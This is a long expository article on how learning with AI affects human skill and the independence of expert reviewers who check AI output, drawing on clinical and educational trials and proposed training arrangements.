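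Several things could limit how far an AI-taught expert shares the AI's errors. She still examines patients, reads original documents and sees how cases turn out, none of which comes from the AI. Her school can teach with one system while the hospital uses another, though models from different vendors often train on overlapping text. Teachers can also correct the AI's errors before students absorb them. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, faculty reviewed cases students had made with AI, and students said they might otherwise have taken in false information. This safeguard depends on teachers being able to spot the errors themselves, and most of today's teachers learned without AI.

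### When more skill makes up for less independence

Ghanem's reply may therefore weaken without failing completely, and the upskilling argument may be right at the same time. A reviewer could become both more skilled and more correlated with the AI. By the definition of the coincident-failure ratio, the formula becomes:

escape rate = AI's average error rate × reviewer's average miss rate × coincident-failure ratio

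If two reviewers check the same AI on the same mix of cases, the AI's error rate cancels out of the comparison. The AI-taught reviewer lets fewer errors through when her miss rate times her ratio is smaller than the same product for the pre-AI reviewer. The table shows the break-even ratio if the pre-AI reviewer misses 20% of errors on average.

| AI-taught reviewer's average miss rate | Break-even ratio if the pre-AI ratio is 1.0 | Break-even ratio if the pre-AI ratio is 1.5 |
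|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 13% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A reviewer who halves her average miss rate can double her ratio and still check as well as before. The last column shows why it matters whether earlier experts were independent of AI. If their ratio was already 1.5, their successors' ratio can be higher before they check worse than the earlier experts did. Knight and Leveson's result cannot be used to estimate the earlier experts' ratio, because it concerns programmers failing alongside other programmers.

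In the earlier worked example, Carla missed 12.8% of errors on average, compared with Anna's 20%. She would have broken even with Anna at a ratio of about 1.6, but hers was 4.7. The optimists have in mind an AI-taught reviewer more like the hypothetical Fay, who misses 10% of errors on ordinary cases and 22% in the blind spot, with a ratio of 1.6. Fay is slightly worse than Anna in the blind spot, but errors get past her in only 1.1% of all cases, compared with 1.2% for Anna.

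Her margin is thin because, as with Carla, skill on ordinary cases does little to offset misses in the blind spot. A reviewer who missed more than about 29% of the errors there would do worse than Anna, even if they caught every error on ordinary cases. This limit falls as the AI improves on ordinary cases. If the AI's error rate on those cases fell from 2% to 0.5% and its blind spot stayed the same, the blind spot would account for 90% of its errors, and the limit would fall to about 22%.

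So the upskilling argument depends on which skills improve. Practice on cases the AI invents and marks will probably help most with what the AI already does well. Practice on cases with known outcomes, chosen because an AI system got them wrong, could produce reviewers like Dev, who was weaker than Anna overall but caught more of the AI's errors. Since Ghanem expects the ratio to change with every new model, a school that taught this way would have to keep collecting new AI errors.

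## The view that the outcome depends on who does the thinking during training

Some researchers and medical teachers think that how well people learn depends on which parts of the task they still do themselves, rather than on whether they use AI. On this view, practice with AI could produce a reviewer like Carla or one like Dev.

Suppose two trainee radiologists use the same software on the same hundred scans. One reads the AI's report, glances at the scan and moves on. The other writes her own report, compares it with the AI's and goes back to the scan wherever they differ. If the middle position is right, this difference affects the outcome of their training, and a study that recorded only that both had used AI would miss it.

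### The help on offer and the work the learner does

Fan separates the *assigned condition*, which is the help designers set a system to give, from the *realised allocation*, which is how the work is actually divided in use. Assigned conditions range from supplying answers, through hints and feedback, to marking the learner's own attempt. The work includes planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting. The allocation can differ from the assigned condition, as when a student clicks through a tutor's hints until the answer appears, or when a lawyer whose software writes whole clauses drafts her own first and uses the software's version to look for gaps.

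Learners can also keep doing one kind of work themselves while AI takes over another. Fan cites a trial in which 968 adults practised empathic conversation while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations (SD) on most measures, enough to lift an average person above about five in six of a comparison group. This looks like a good way to learn a task, but when a trainee writes reports and AI marks them, the AI does the verifying that she will have to do as a reviewer. Teachers who want good reviewers have to decide which thinking to leave to the trainee, as well as how much.

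There is stronger evidence for the effect of the type of help learners are assigned than for the effect of how they and the AI actually divide the thinking. Fan found three trials that randomly assigned the type of help, and the type could improve or worsen results. In one, a tutor that gave answers caused a loss, but students whose tutor gave only hints showed no detectable loss. No trial in Fan's review randomised how the thinking was actually divided. Researchers observed that people who asked AI for explanations tended to keep what they had learned, but stronger or keener students may be more likely to ask for them. Fan therefore treats the middle position's central claim as a strong but unproven candidate.

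Telling students to use AI well may not change what they do with it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham took a 15-minute Esperanto lesson and practised for about 20 minutes. Some had ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT with brief written guidance on using it to learn, and some could only browse the web. On a test without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed from the browsing group, and students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions. In another trial, guided use raised scores on an unaided test by 0.86 SD, while unguided use raised them by 0.09 SD. It is therefore hard to interpret results from students who had "guidance" without knowing whether it changed how they worked.

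Fan proposes an experiment that would test the middle position more directly by keeping the AI model constant and randomly assigning people to receive answers, hints, feedback on an attempt or an evaluation of an attempt. Each group would include both beginners and more experienced people. Researchers would also study the transcripts to see which parts of the work the learner and the AI each did. If learners who did the work themselves gained no more unaided skill than those who received answers, that would count against the middle position. AI companies have already released learning modes meant to have students do more of the work, but Fan found no public evaluation of their effect on learning by mid-2026.

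### When effort helps

Psychologists use the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make practice harder but learning more durable, such as having to recall something from memory or correct one's own mistakes. A trainee who covers the labels on photographs of skin conditions and names each condition from memory will make more mistakes that afternoon than one who reads the labels, but she will probably recognise more of the conditions a month later. Fan argues that an assistant that takes over this effort by default would also take away chances to learn.

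*Productive failure* is a teaching method, associated with the learning scientist Manu Kapur, in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. A class might receive the scores of two basketball players and try to invent a measure of which player is more consistent. Most of the students' formulas will work badly. When the teacher then explains standard deviation, the students can see what it is for and where their own formulas went wrong. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites Kapur among the researchers whose work predicts that active effort produces more durable learning than passive study. The method needs both the attempt and the explanation, so it doesn't work if a chatbot explains the solution immediately or if a student working alone never gets the explanation.

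The *expertise reversal effect* is the finding that support which helps a beginner can hinder someone more advanced. A first-year lawyer can learn a lot from a contract with a note beside every clause. A fifth-year lawyer would probably learn more from the contract without notes, because she already knows most of what is in them and they distract her from her own reading. An AI tutor that gives the same help every year could therefore help a trainee at first but hinder her later.

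Beginners can also have too little support. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students that compared types of AI feedback. The odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students who received direct instructions as for students who received only questions meant to make them reflect. A mixture of the two led to the most revision. Revising is only an indirect sign of learning, but the result suggests that beginners often can't turn a reflective question into action.

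Productive failure leaves beginners to struggle, while expertise reversal favours giving them plenty of support. The two are compatible if the struggle is short and help follows, but neither specifies how long a teacher should wait. Research on medical students has not answered this either. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, a review of 28 studies, concluded that the learner's stage affects which kind of AI help is suitable, but the studies rarely measured directly how AI changed learners' reasoning.

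### Six arrangements for training

Teachers and researchers have proposed several ways to leave the important work with trainees. The table lists what each requires of the people involved and what it seems likely to protect. The last column is an inference from the escape-rate formula.

| Arrangement | Trainee's part | Teacher's part | Likely to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Records an answer before seeing the AI's | Checks that she did | Independence on each case, and some skill |
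| Delayed access | Learns the basics without AI | Decides when she is competent | Skill |
| Periods without AI | Handles some cases unaided | Schedules the cases and marks the results | Skill she already has |
| Planted errors | Looks for faults in AI output | Collects or invents the faults | Skill, and independence if the faults resemble the AI's own |
| DEFT-AI | Explains and defends her reasoning | Questions her and advises on AI use | Both, if the teacher's judgement is independent |
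| AI-free group | Trains without AI throughout | Runs a separate course | Both, for members of the group |

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, in every case. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, supports this with the department's finding that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did so too, especially when the AI's explanation came first.

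The evidence on accuracy is less favourable. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosing cases scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and 82% when they saw it afterwards. The difference between the two AI groups could easily have been due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who relied on it would usually have done well. These average scores can't show whether the clinicians who answered first caught more of the AI's errors.

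Who answers first also affects the AI's diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a later analysis of 58 cases from this trial. The AI repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A doctor who types in her diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may get her own view back, so she should write down her answer where the AI can't read it.

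Answering first should also build skill, because the trainee must make a diagnosis every time. It probably works better if the answer is specific and someone marks it. In one trial, teaching medical students cognitive forcing, in which doctors deliberately stop to question their first impression, did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Answering first won't help a trainee who has already learned one of the AI's errors as fact, since she will write down the same wrong answer.

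### Waiting for basic competence

*Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes restricting trainees' access until they have basic competence, and some schools already have similar rules. Under UBC (2026), the University of British Columbia's guidelines for medical students, students should not use AI to generate diagnoses or treatment plans independently. In their first three years, they may not independently use software that drafts notes from consultations, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent.

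In a trial reported in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers gave 75 students in a course on mathematical proof early access to an AI support system and made 78 others wait. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework after adjustment for earlier work. On the next midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52. After adjustment for the first midterm, the early group was about 2.5 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6 points behind to 0.7 ahead. Waiting may have helped a little or not at all, and the early group's higher homework marks did not reflect better unaided performance.

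The researchers set the date of access in advance, so the trial didn't test the proposal that trainees should get AI once they are competent. A school that wanted to do this would need a way to measure competence. *Why Medical Education Without Artificial Intelligence Still Matters* (Verdonk, 2026), a letter that was not peer reviewed, suggests setting thresholds of unaided proficiency, which a school could use to decide when to grant access.

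Waiting to use AI delays the quick feedback it can give. Waiting also protects independence less reliably than it protects skill, because a student who waits two years may still learn from slides and practice questions that her teachers made with the same AI.

### Regular work without AI

Pilots practise flying by hand on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is light, and EU rules require them to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that doctors similarly do a minimum of unaided practice and have unannounced breaks from AI. Verdonk also proposes exercises in which trainees lose access to AI, partly because they may later work in remote clinics or military operations where it is unavailable. Hospitals could use the unaided cases as a benchmark. Britain's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly,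 but few other parts of medicine do this once doctors have qualified.

Aviation's experience suggests that these habits are worthwhile but not enough. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes the loss of manual skill as reversible if airlines act on it. But it also recounts the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013, long after the industry had reformed its training. The pilots had misconfigured the automatic throttle and didn't notice that the plane was flying too slowly.

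The Polish colonoscopy study also gives a reason for caution. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the 19 endoscopists performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the software arrived, about 34 each. If the software caused the fall in their detection rate, those unaided procedures did not prevent it. This may be because endoscopists usually don't find out when they miss a growth. A trainee who reads scans without AI but never learns the biopsy results would have the same problem. She would need practice cases with known outcomes and someone to go through her mistakes with her.

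Breaks from AI won't build a skill that a trainee never acquired, and a trainee who has learned the AI's errors will repeat them when working alone.

### The limit of AI-literacy courses

Teaching people how AI works and where it fails would be cheaper than any of these arrangements. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

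Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For 22 physicians, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Around 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

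Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. With error-free advice, 90.5% put the correct diagnosis first, compared with 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The flawed advice was wrong in only three of the six cases. If the averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with good advice, the gap on the cases where the AI was wrong was about twice the average gap.

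The trial compared good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group. A group without ChatGPT might also have scored below 84.9%. Sánchez adds that the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done worse without the course. It does show that 20 hours of teaching did not make them safe from bad advice.

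The physicians presumably knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but they still had to work out which recommendations were wrong. That takes medical knowledge, time and some reason to doubt a particular answer. A system can provide that reason by warning users about individual answers, and physicians did better with such warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Training can instead give people practice at finding the errors.

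### Practice at finding planted errors

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. *From authoring to editing* proposes that trainees, starting before their first hospital placements, check an AI-written note after a simulated consultation for wrong facts, omissions, invented details and statements attributed to the wrong person. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause whenever the AI's advice conflicts with what the doctor sees at the bedside.

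Teachers have started to try related exercises. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a built-in chatbot. To establish that such a course is good, teachers would also have to show that students catch more errors months later, in new cases, without being told to look for them.

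The choice of errors determines whether the practice builds independence. In the worked example, blind-spot cases made up 10% of cases but accounted for 70% of the AI's errors. If a teacher planted 100 errors at random across all cases, about 10 would fall in the blind spot, compared with about 70 if she collected 100 of the AI's real errors. Practice on randomly planted errors might lower a trainee's miss rate on ordinary cases, but it could leave her almost as weak as Carla on blind-spot cases.

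Teachers should also include things the AI failed to mention in their exercises, because people may stop looking where the AI has raised no concern. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The experiment was small and deliberately included a high share of cases the AI got wrong, but it suggests that exercises containing only false statements would miss an important kind of error.

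Trainees also need practice with plenty of correct AI output. If half the notes in an exercise contain a serious error, a trainee can score well by distrusting everything, so marking should penalize false alarms as well as missed errors.

### Supervision with DEFT-AI

DEFT-AI is a way for a senior doctor to discuss a case with a trainee who has used AI. Suppose a trainee sees a man with chest pain and a chatbot suggests acid reflux. In the *diagnosis* step, the senior doctor asks what the trainee thinks is wrong and why, what she typed into the chatbot, and whether its answer changed her mind. In the *evidence* step, they discuss which findings fit reflux and which don't, how the chatbot might have reached its answer, and where such tools are known to be weak.

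In the *feedback* step, the trainee first says what she thinks she missed. She might realise that she never told the chatbot that the man's pain comes on when he climbs stairs, which suggests a heart problem. In the *teaching* step, the supervisor explains angina, how to write a better prompt, or both. The discussion ends with a *recommendation* on how the trainee should use AI, which could range from supervised practice to independent use while she monitors herself.

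According to Ethical Psychology's *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a summary for psychologists, supervisors should also teach trainees to recognise two ways of working. A *centaur* delegates some tasks to AI and keeps others, such as diagnosis. A *cyborg* works back and forth with AI on every step. Abdulnour and colleagues prefer the centaur style for high-risk work, and UBC tells its students the same.

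DEFT-AI checks who actually did the thinking more directly than the other arrangements, because the supervisor asks about it. But the answers can mislead the supervisor, since the question about prompts assumes that the trainee has already used the chatbot, and the trainee may be reciting its reasoning as their own. UBC's version for students reduces this risk by starting earlier, with the question "What is MY differential before AI?" (a differential is a list of possible diagnoses). *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, another summary of the method, mentions asking trainees to present cases without AI, which would also reveal how much they rely on it.

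The case for DEFT-AI rests mainly on general arguments about critical thinking. The method also takes supervisors' time, which hospitals would have to pay for. Abdulnour and colleagues note that many trainees handle language models better than their supervisors do. A supervisor can still ask good questions about a tool she doesn't know well, as long as she knows the medicine and didn't learn it from the same AI as the trainee.

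### A group trained without AI

Lord Sales's "expert cadre" would go further than any of these methods if its members trained entirely without AI. They would have to give up tools their colleagues use every day, and their teachers would have to maintain a separate course with materials and practice cases that did not come from AI. In return, the profession would keep an independent baseline.

The evidence for training a cadre without AI is indirect. Pre-AI cohorts became skilled without it, but the evidence that they would have learned less with it is mixed. Choosing the cadre at random from willing recruits would keep differences in talent from distorting the comparison with those trained with AI, although people willing to train without AI may differ from other trainees.

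Keeping an AI-free group separate would be difficult. In the proof course, none of the 78 students who had to wait sent a message through the course's AI system, but its logs would not record any use of other chatbots at home. Members of an AI-free group would read articles that colleagues wrote with AI and hear AI diagnoses. If experienced doctors can lose skill within three months, as the colonoscopy study suggests, members would also have to keep working without AI after they qualified, or at least record their own answers before consulting it.

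## What students taught with AI can do without it

Several research teams have given learners AI help, taken it away and then tested them. In some of these trials the learners did worse than people who never had AI, and in others they did better. The trials used different kinds of help, comparison groups and delays before the test, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand Turkish high school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice, then set them an exam without AI. One group practised with a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and would give full solutions. Another used the same model with instructions to offer hints that teachers had designed. A comparison group practised with a textbook and notes.

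According to Fan, pupils with the answer-giving assistant scored 48% higher than the comparison group on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving assistant scored 127% higher in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought both groups were far ahead. If the comparison group had averaged 40 marks out of 100 on both, the answer-giving group would have averaged 59 in practice and 33 on the exam, and the hint-giving group 91 and about 40.

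The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but as Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) note in *Turning Errors into Successes*, these pupils learned no more than those with a textbook and notes. In a trial with 117 students by Yizhou Fan (a different Fan) and colleagues, ChatGPT improved the students' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

### When the answers stop

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how people perform just after losing an assistant that answers everything. They ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through twelve fraction problems, and about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model every solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the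 assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%.

Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. People with the assistant could pass this check by copying, so the researchers kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the comparison group. Removing the weakest people raised the comparison group's average.

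The researchers fixed this in the second experiment by screening 667 new people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and this six-point difference is the better estimate for fractions. In the third experiment, 201 people answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Those who had lost the assistant got 76% right, and the others got 89%.

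Each session lasted about 15 minutes, too short for an adult to forget how to subtract fractions, so the drop may partly reflect effort. Participants could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The AI group skipped more in all three experiments, although in the second the difference could easily have been due to chance. Each time, the extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in solved problems (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13). A reviewer who gives up sooner will also miss some errors that she knows enough to find.

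Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to reduce the effect of prior knowledge. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. The 124 participants, all graduates, solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and deducted less than a fifth of the point earned for solving a puzzle. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a small deduction, a larger deduction or no access to help.

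In the last phase all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had access to cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had no help. Their overall improvement was also smaller, although the difference passed only a lenient statistical test. The evidence that cheap help slowed learning is therefore weak. The effect may have been small because many people didn't want the help, since 33 of the 82 participants who could ask for it never did.

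Wu and colleagues also found that scores from the AI phase gave biased predictions of later unaided scores. The predictions were 0.22 correct objects per minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for people who had not. These errors are modest compared with the 3.42 correct objects per minute that people who had asked for help averaged at the end. But a school that promoted trainees based on their AI-assisted results would likewise overrate those who relied on AI and underrate those who did not.

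### Trials in which AI helped

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes report a more favourable result from Middlebury College in the United States. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Some students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the others could use a search engine, Wikipedia and the college library's website.

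All the students took a short test straight afterwards, without AI or notes. Those who had learned without AI averaged 56%, and those who had been free to use it scored about seven points higher (0.28 SD). On a longer, unannounced test a week later, the gap was about four points (0.21 SD). If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating. Students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD when students who admitted it are excluded. On the test a week later, nobody was seen breaking the rules or admitted to it, so cheating is less likely to explain the smaller delayed gain, though that gain is less certain statistically.

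The experiment also removed one of the main ways AI might harm learning. Students all had the same 35 minutes in a laboratory with little else to do, so they had no reason to use AI to finish early. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. In ordinary coursework, many students probably use AI to save time, and Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

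*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in real courses with 7,200 students in 55 classes from spring 2025 to spring 2026. University teachers built their own AI tutors, practice exercises and simulated business contacts for students to question, in subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term.

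They then compared how much each class's exam results had changed from earlier years, counting only exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Results rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI, enough to lift an average student above about 63% of a comparison group. The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true gain could be very small or very large.

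Bastani and Sungu, who had found the loss in Turkish schools, also worked on this trial. The team attributes the better result to letting teachers design tools for their own students. But no class in the trial used tools designed by someone else, so this explanation remains untested. Most of the teachers also required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer, which might account for the gain on its own.

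Students in the comparison classes presumably used ordinary chatbots at home, as most students now do. If many of them used chatbots to get answers, the teachers' tools may have looked effective partly because they replaced a worse kind of help. The trial would then be good evidence that teachers can improve on students' unsupervised use of AI, but weaker evidence that students learn more with AI than without it.

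### What the comparison group was doing

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial in which British pupils revised for science GCSEs, the exams they take at about 16, either with an AI tutor called Medly or in their usual way. On the final test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks and the other group 11.39 after adjustment, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. An AI tutor that works better than revising alone may still be worse than a good lesson.

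Nearly a third of the 929 pupils who began this trial did not take the final test, 33% of the group without Medly and 28% of the group with it. Nobody knows how the missing pupils would have done. The real gain was larger than measured if they were mainly weaker pupils, because their absence made the group without Medly look better, but smaller if they were mainly strong pupils who saw no point in another test.

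In a university physics trial by Kestin and colleagues, students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class, in which they work through problems together instead of only listening. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), which cites the trial, notes that researchers had designed the tutor for teaching. Active learning is a demanding comparison because it raises scores by an average of 0.47 SD in undergraduate science and mathematics, according to a review that Li and colleagues cite. But students in the physics trial could choose how long they spent on the material, so the result combines the effects of the tutor and the time spent.

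Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, compared AI with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The 165 pupils, from five British secondary schools, did at least as well with the AI as with a human tutor on every measure of learning. Expert tutors read each AI message before the pupil did and could rewrite it. They approved 76% of the messages with at most a tiny edit. The pupils' results therefore depended partly on people who could judge what the AI had written.

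Averages across trials hide these differences. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised trials that had tested people without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That figure may be too high. Fan cites a review of mathematics education research that found signs of substantial publication bias, which means that disappointing results are less likely to be published. She also cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects they were testing for.

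### When learners decide how to use it

Asher and colleagues report that most pupils barely used Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the online education charity Khan Academy, in Oreopoulos and Low's two-year randomised trial. The trial took place in 18 middle schools, where pupils had the tutor during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Almost all of them tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Pupils engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

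Scores on standardised tests rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. That is about what other researchers found for Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI, and far below the 0.32 SD that Asher and colleagues give for human tutoring. This is a poor result for the tutor as pupils used it, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have learned if they had discussed their mistakes with it every day.

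Asher and colleagues designed a tutor that offered help without being asked. They recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the length of fence around a field beside a river. Participants practised on three similar problems, such as one about a dog yard with a gate, and had to attempt each before getting feedback. One group saw only the correct equation, a second also read a general explanation, and a third read an explanation of their own mistake, which an AI model wrote on the spot. In the fourth group, an AI tutor asked guiding questions until the learner found the answer or had received six replies.

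People who used the questioning tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On harder versions of the practised problems a few minutes later, they scored nine points higher (0.24 SD) than people who had read explanations. They did no better on the two questions that went beyond the practised skills. The conversations took 13 minutes, against about seven for the explanations, so the advantage might have disappeared if the other groups had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. The researchers had predicted that the tutor would not help, so their expectations did not favour this result, but the nine-point difference only just reached statistical significance.

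Explanations tailored to each person's mistake worked no better than general ones, and neither reliably worked better than just showing the answer. Yet people who read explanations rated their feedback as more helpful. Similarly, the Middlebury students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their scores on the later test by about 25 points, but the actual gain was four. Learners who choose their own help may therefore choose the kind that feels useful, even if it doesn't help them more.

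Comparisons between people who used the same tool in different ways are also hard to interpret, because people chose how to use it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. This may not mean that hints protect skill, because people who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, more than the comparison group, although neither had any help. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more willing to work from the start, even though the groups' scores on the first three problems did not differ significantly. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

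In the Middlebury data, students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in essays that graders rated 1.5 SD above the comparison group's. A week later, without AI, their essays were slightly, but not reliably, worse than the comparison group's. But only 9% of AI users, six or seven people, had it write for them. Students who had used it for explanations kept most of their gains. Contractor and Reyes report that Strömberg and colleagues found a loss in exam scores in Chinese secondary schools, mostly among AI users who finished their homework fastest. Users who spent as long on homework as classmates without AI scored the same as those classmates. Spending more time may have protected them, or more diligent pupils may spend longer on homework anyway.

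Trials that steer randomly chosen people towards one kind of AI use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish one, which compared giving hints with giving answers. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher afterwards. In the other two, a more structured tutor and a page of written guidance made no difference to scores. Steering usually helps, but learners can ignore advice more easily than they can get around a tool that refuses to give the answer.

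### After a week, a month or a term

Same-day tests of what students learned can make AI look better or worse than it is, because people forget and because the benefits of desirable difficulties often appear only later. At Middlebury the gain from AI was about half as large after a week, although the tests were too imprecise to show that it had shrunk. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes and say they don't know whether the loss would have persisted for hours or days. If it came mainly from a drop in effort, it might have disappeared after a night's sleep.

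Barcaui (2025), a trial that Fan summarises, tested 120 undergraduates after a much longer delay. Some had studied with an unrestricted chatbot and others by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored eleven percentage points lower. Contractor and Reyes also let students use a chatbot as they liked, but found a gain. Their students worked under supervision for a fixed time, which may have kept them reading, while Barcaui's used the chatbot for coursework. The delay might also explain the difference if students forget what they learn from a chatbot faster than what they work out themselves, but no trial has tested the same students after both a week and several weeks.

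The table lists eight of the results. The last column compares people who had AI help with the group named in the third column.

| Trial | AI help | Compared with | Time of the unaided test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment, 585 adults analysed | Answers on request | No help | At once | 71% solved, against 77% |
| Wu and colleagues, 124 graduates | Correct positions, at a low cost | No help | Same session | Equal accuracy, slower |
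| Asher and colleagues, 400 adults | Guiding questions | Written explanations | Same session | 0.24 SD higher on practised skills |
| Contractor and Reyes, 205 students at the later test | Any use of ChatGPT | Web and library | One week | 0.21 SD higher, possibly by chance |
| Barcaui, 120 students | Any use of a chatbot | Traditional study | 45 days | 11 points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, answer-giving group | Full solutions | Textbook and notes | Same semester | 17% lower |
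| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving group | Hints | Textbook and notes | Same semester | No detectable difference |
| Li and colleagues, 7,200 students | Teachers' own tools | The usual course | Course exams | 0.32 SD higher |

The losses in the table come from assistants that would give students the answer, while guided help led to gains or no detectable loss. The Middlebury result is the exception, since its students had an ordinary chatbot. The type of help therefore looks like the best single explanation for the differing results, but no trial compared all these kinds of help on the same students and the same test.

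All of these learners had also had years of schooling without AI. A student in Li and colleagues' trial who used an AI tutor in her statistics course had learned algebra, and how to study, before such tutors existed. Few classes in that trial used their tools for a second or third term, and even the Khanmigo trial, the longest of these, covered only two years of one subject. An AI-taught cohort will have had AI help in every course, so the harm or benefit of each year may affect how much they gain from the next.

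### Supervised and unsupervised tests

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Sina Rismanchian, Hasan Uzun and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records cover a longer period than any of the trials. They compared word problems, such as those about mixtures or speeds, with graph problems. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back, but this is harder with a graph problem because they have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

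After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, this relative time fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and only 9% among middle-school students. There was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably had less chance to use chatbots alone. Response times in an online placement test showed the same pattern, but only when students were unsupervised, so they had probably not just become quicker at word problems.

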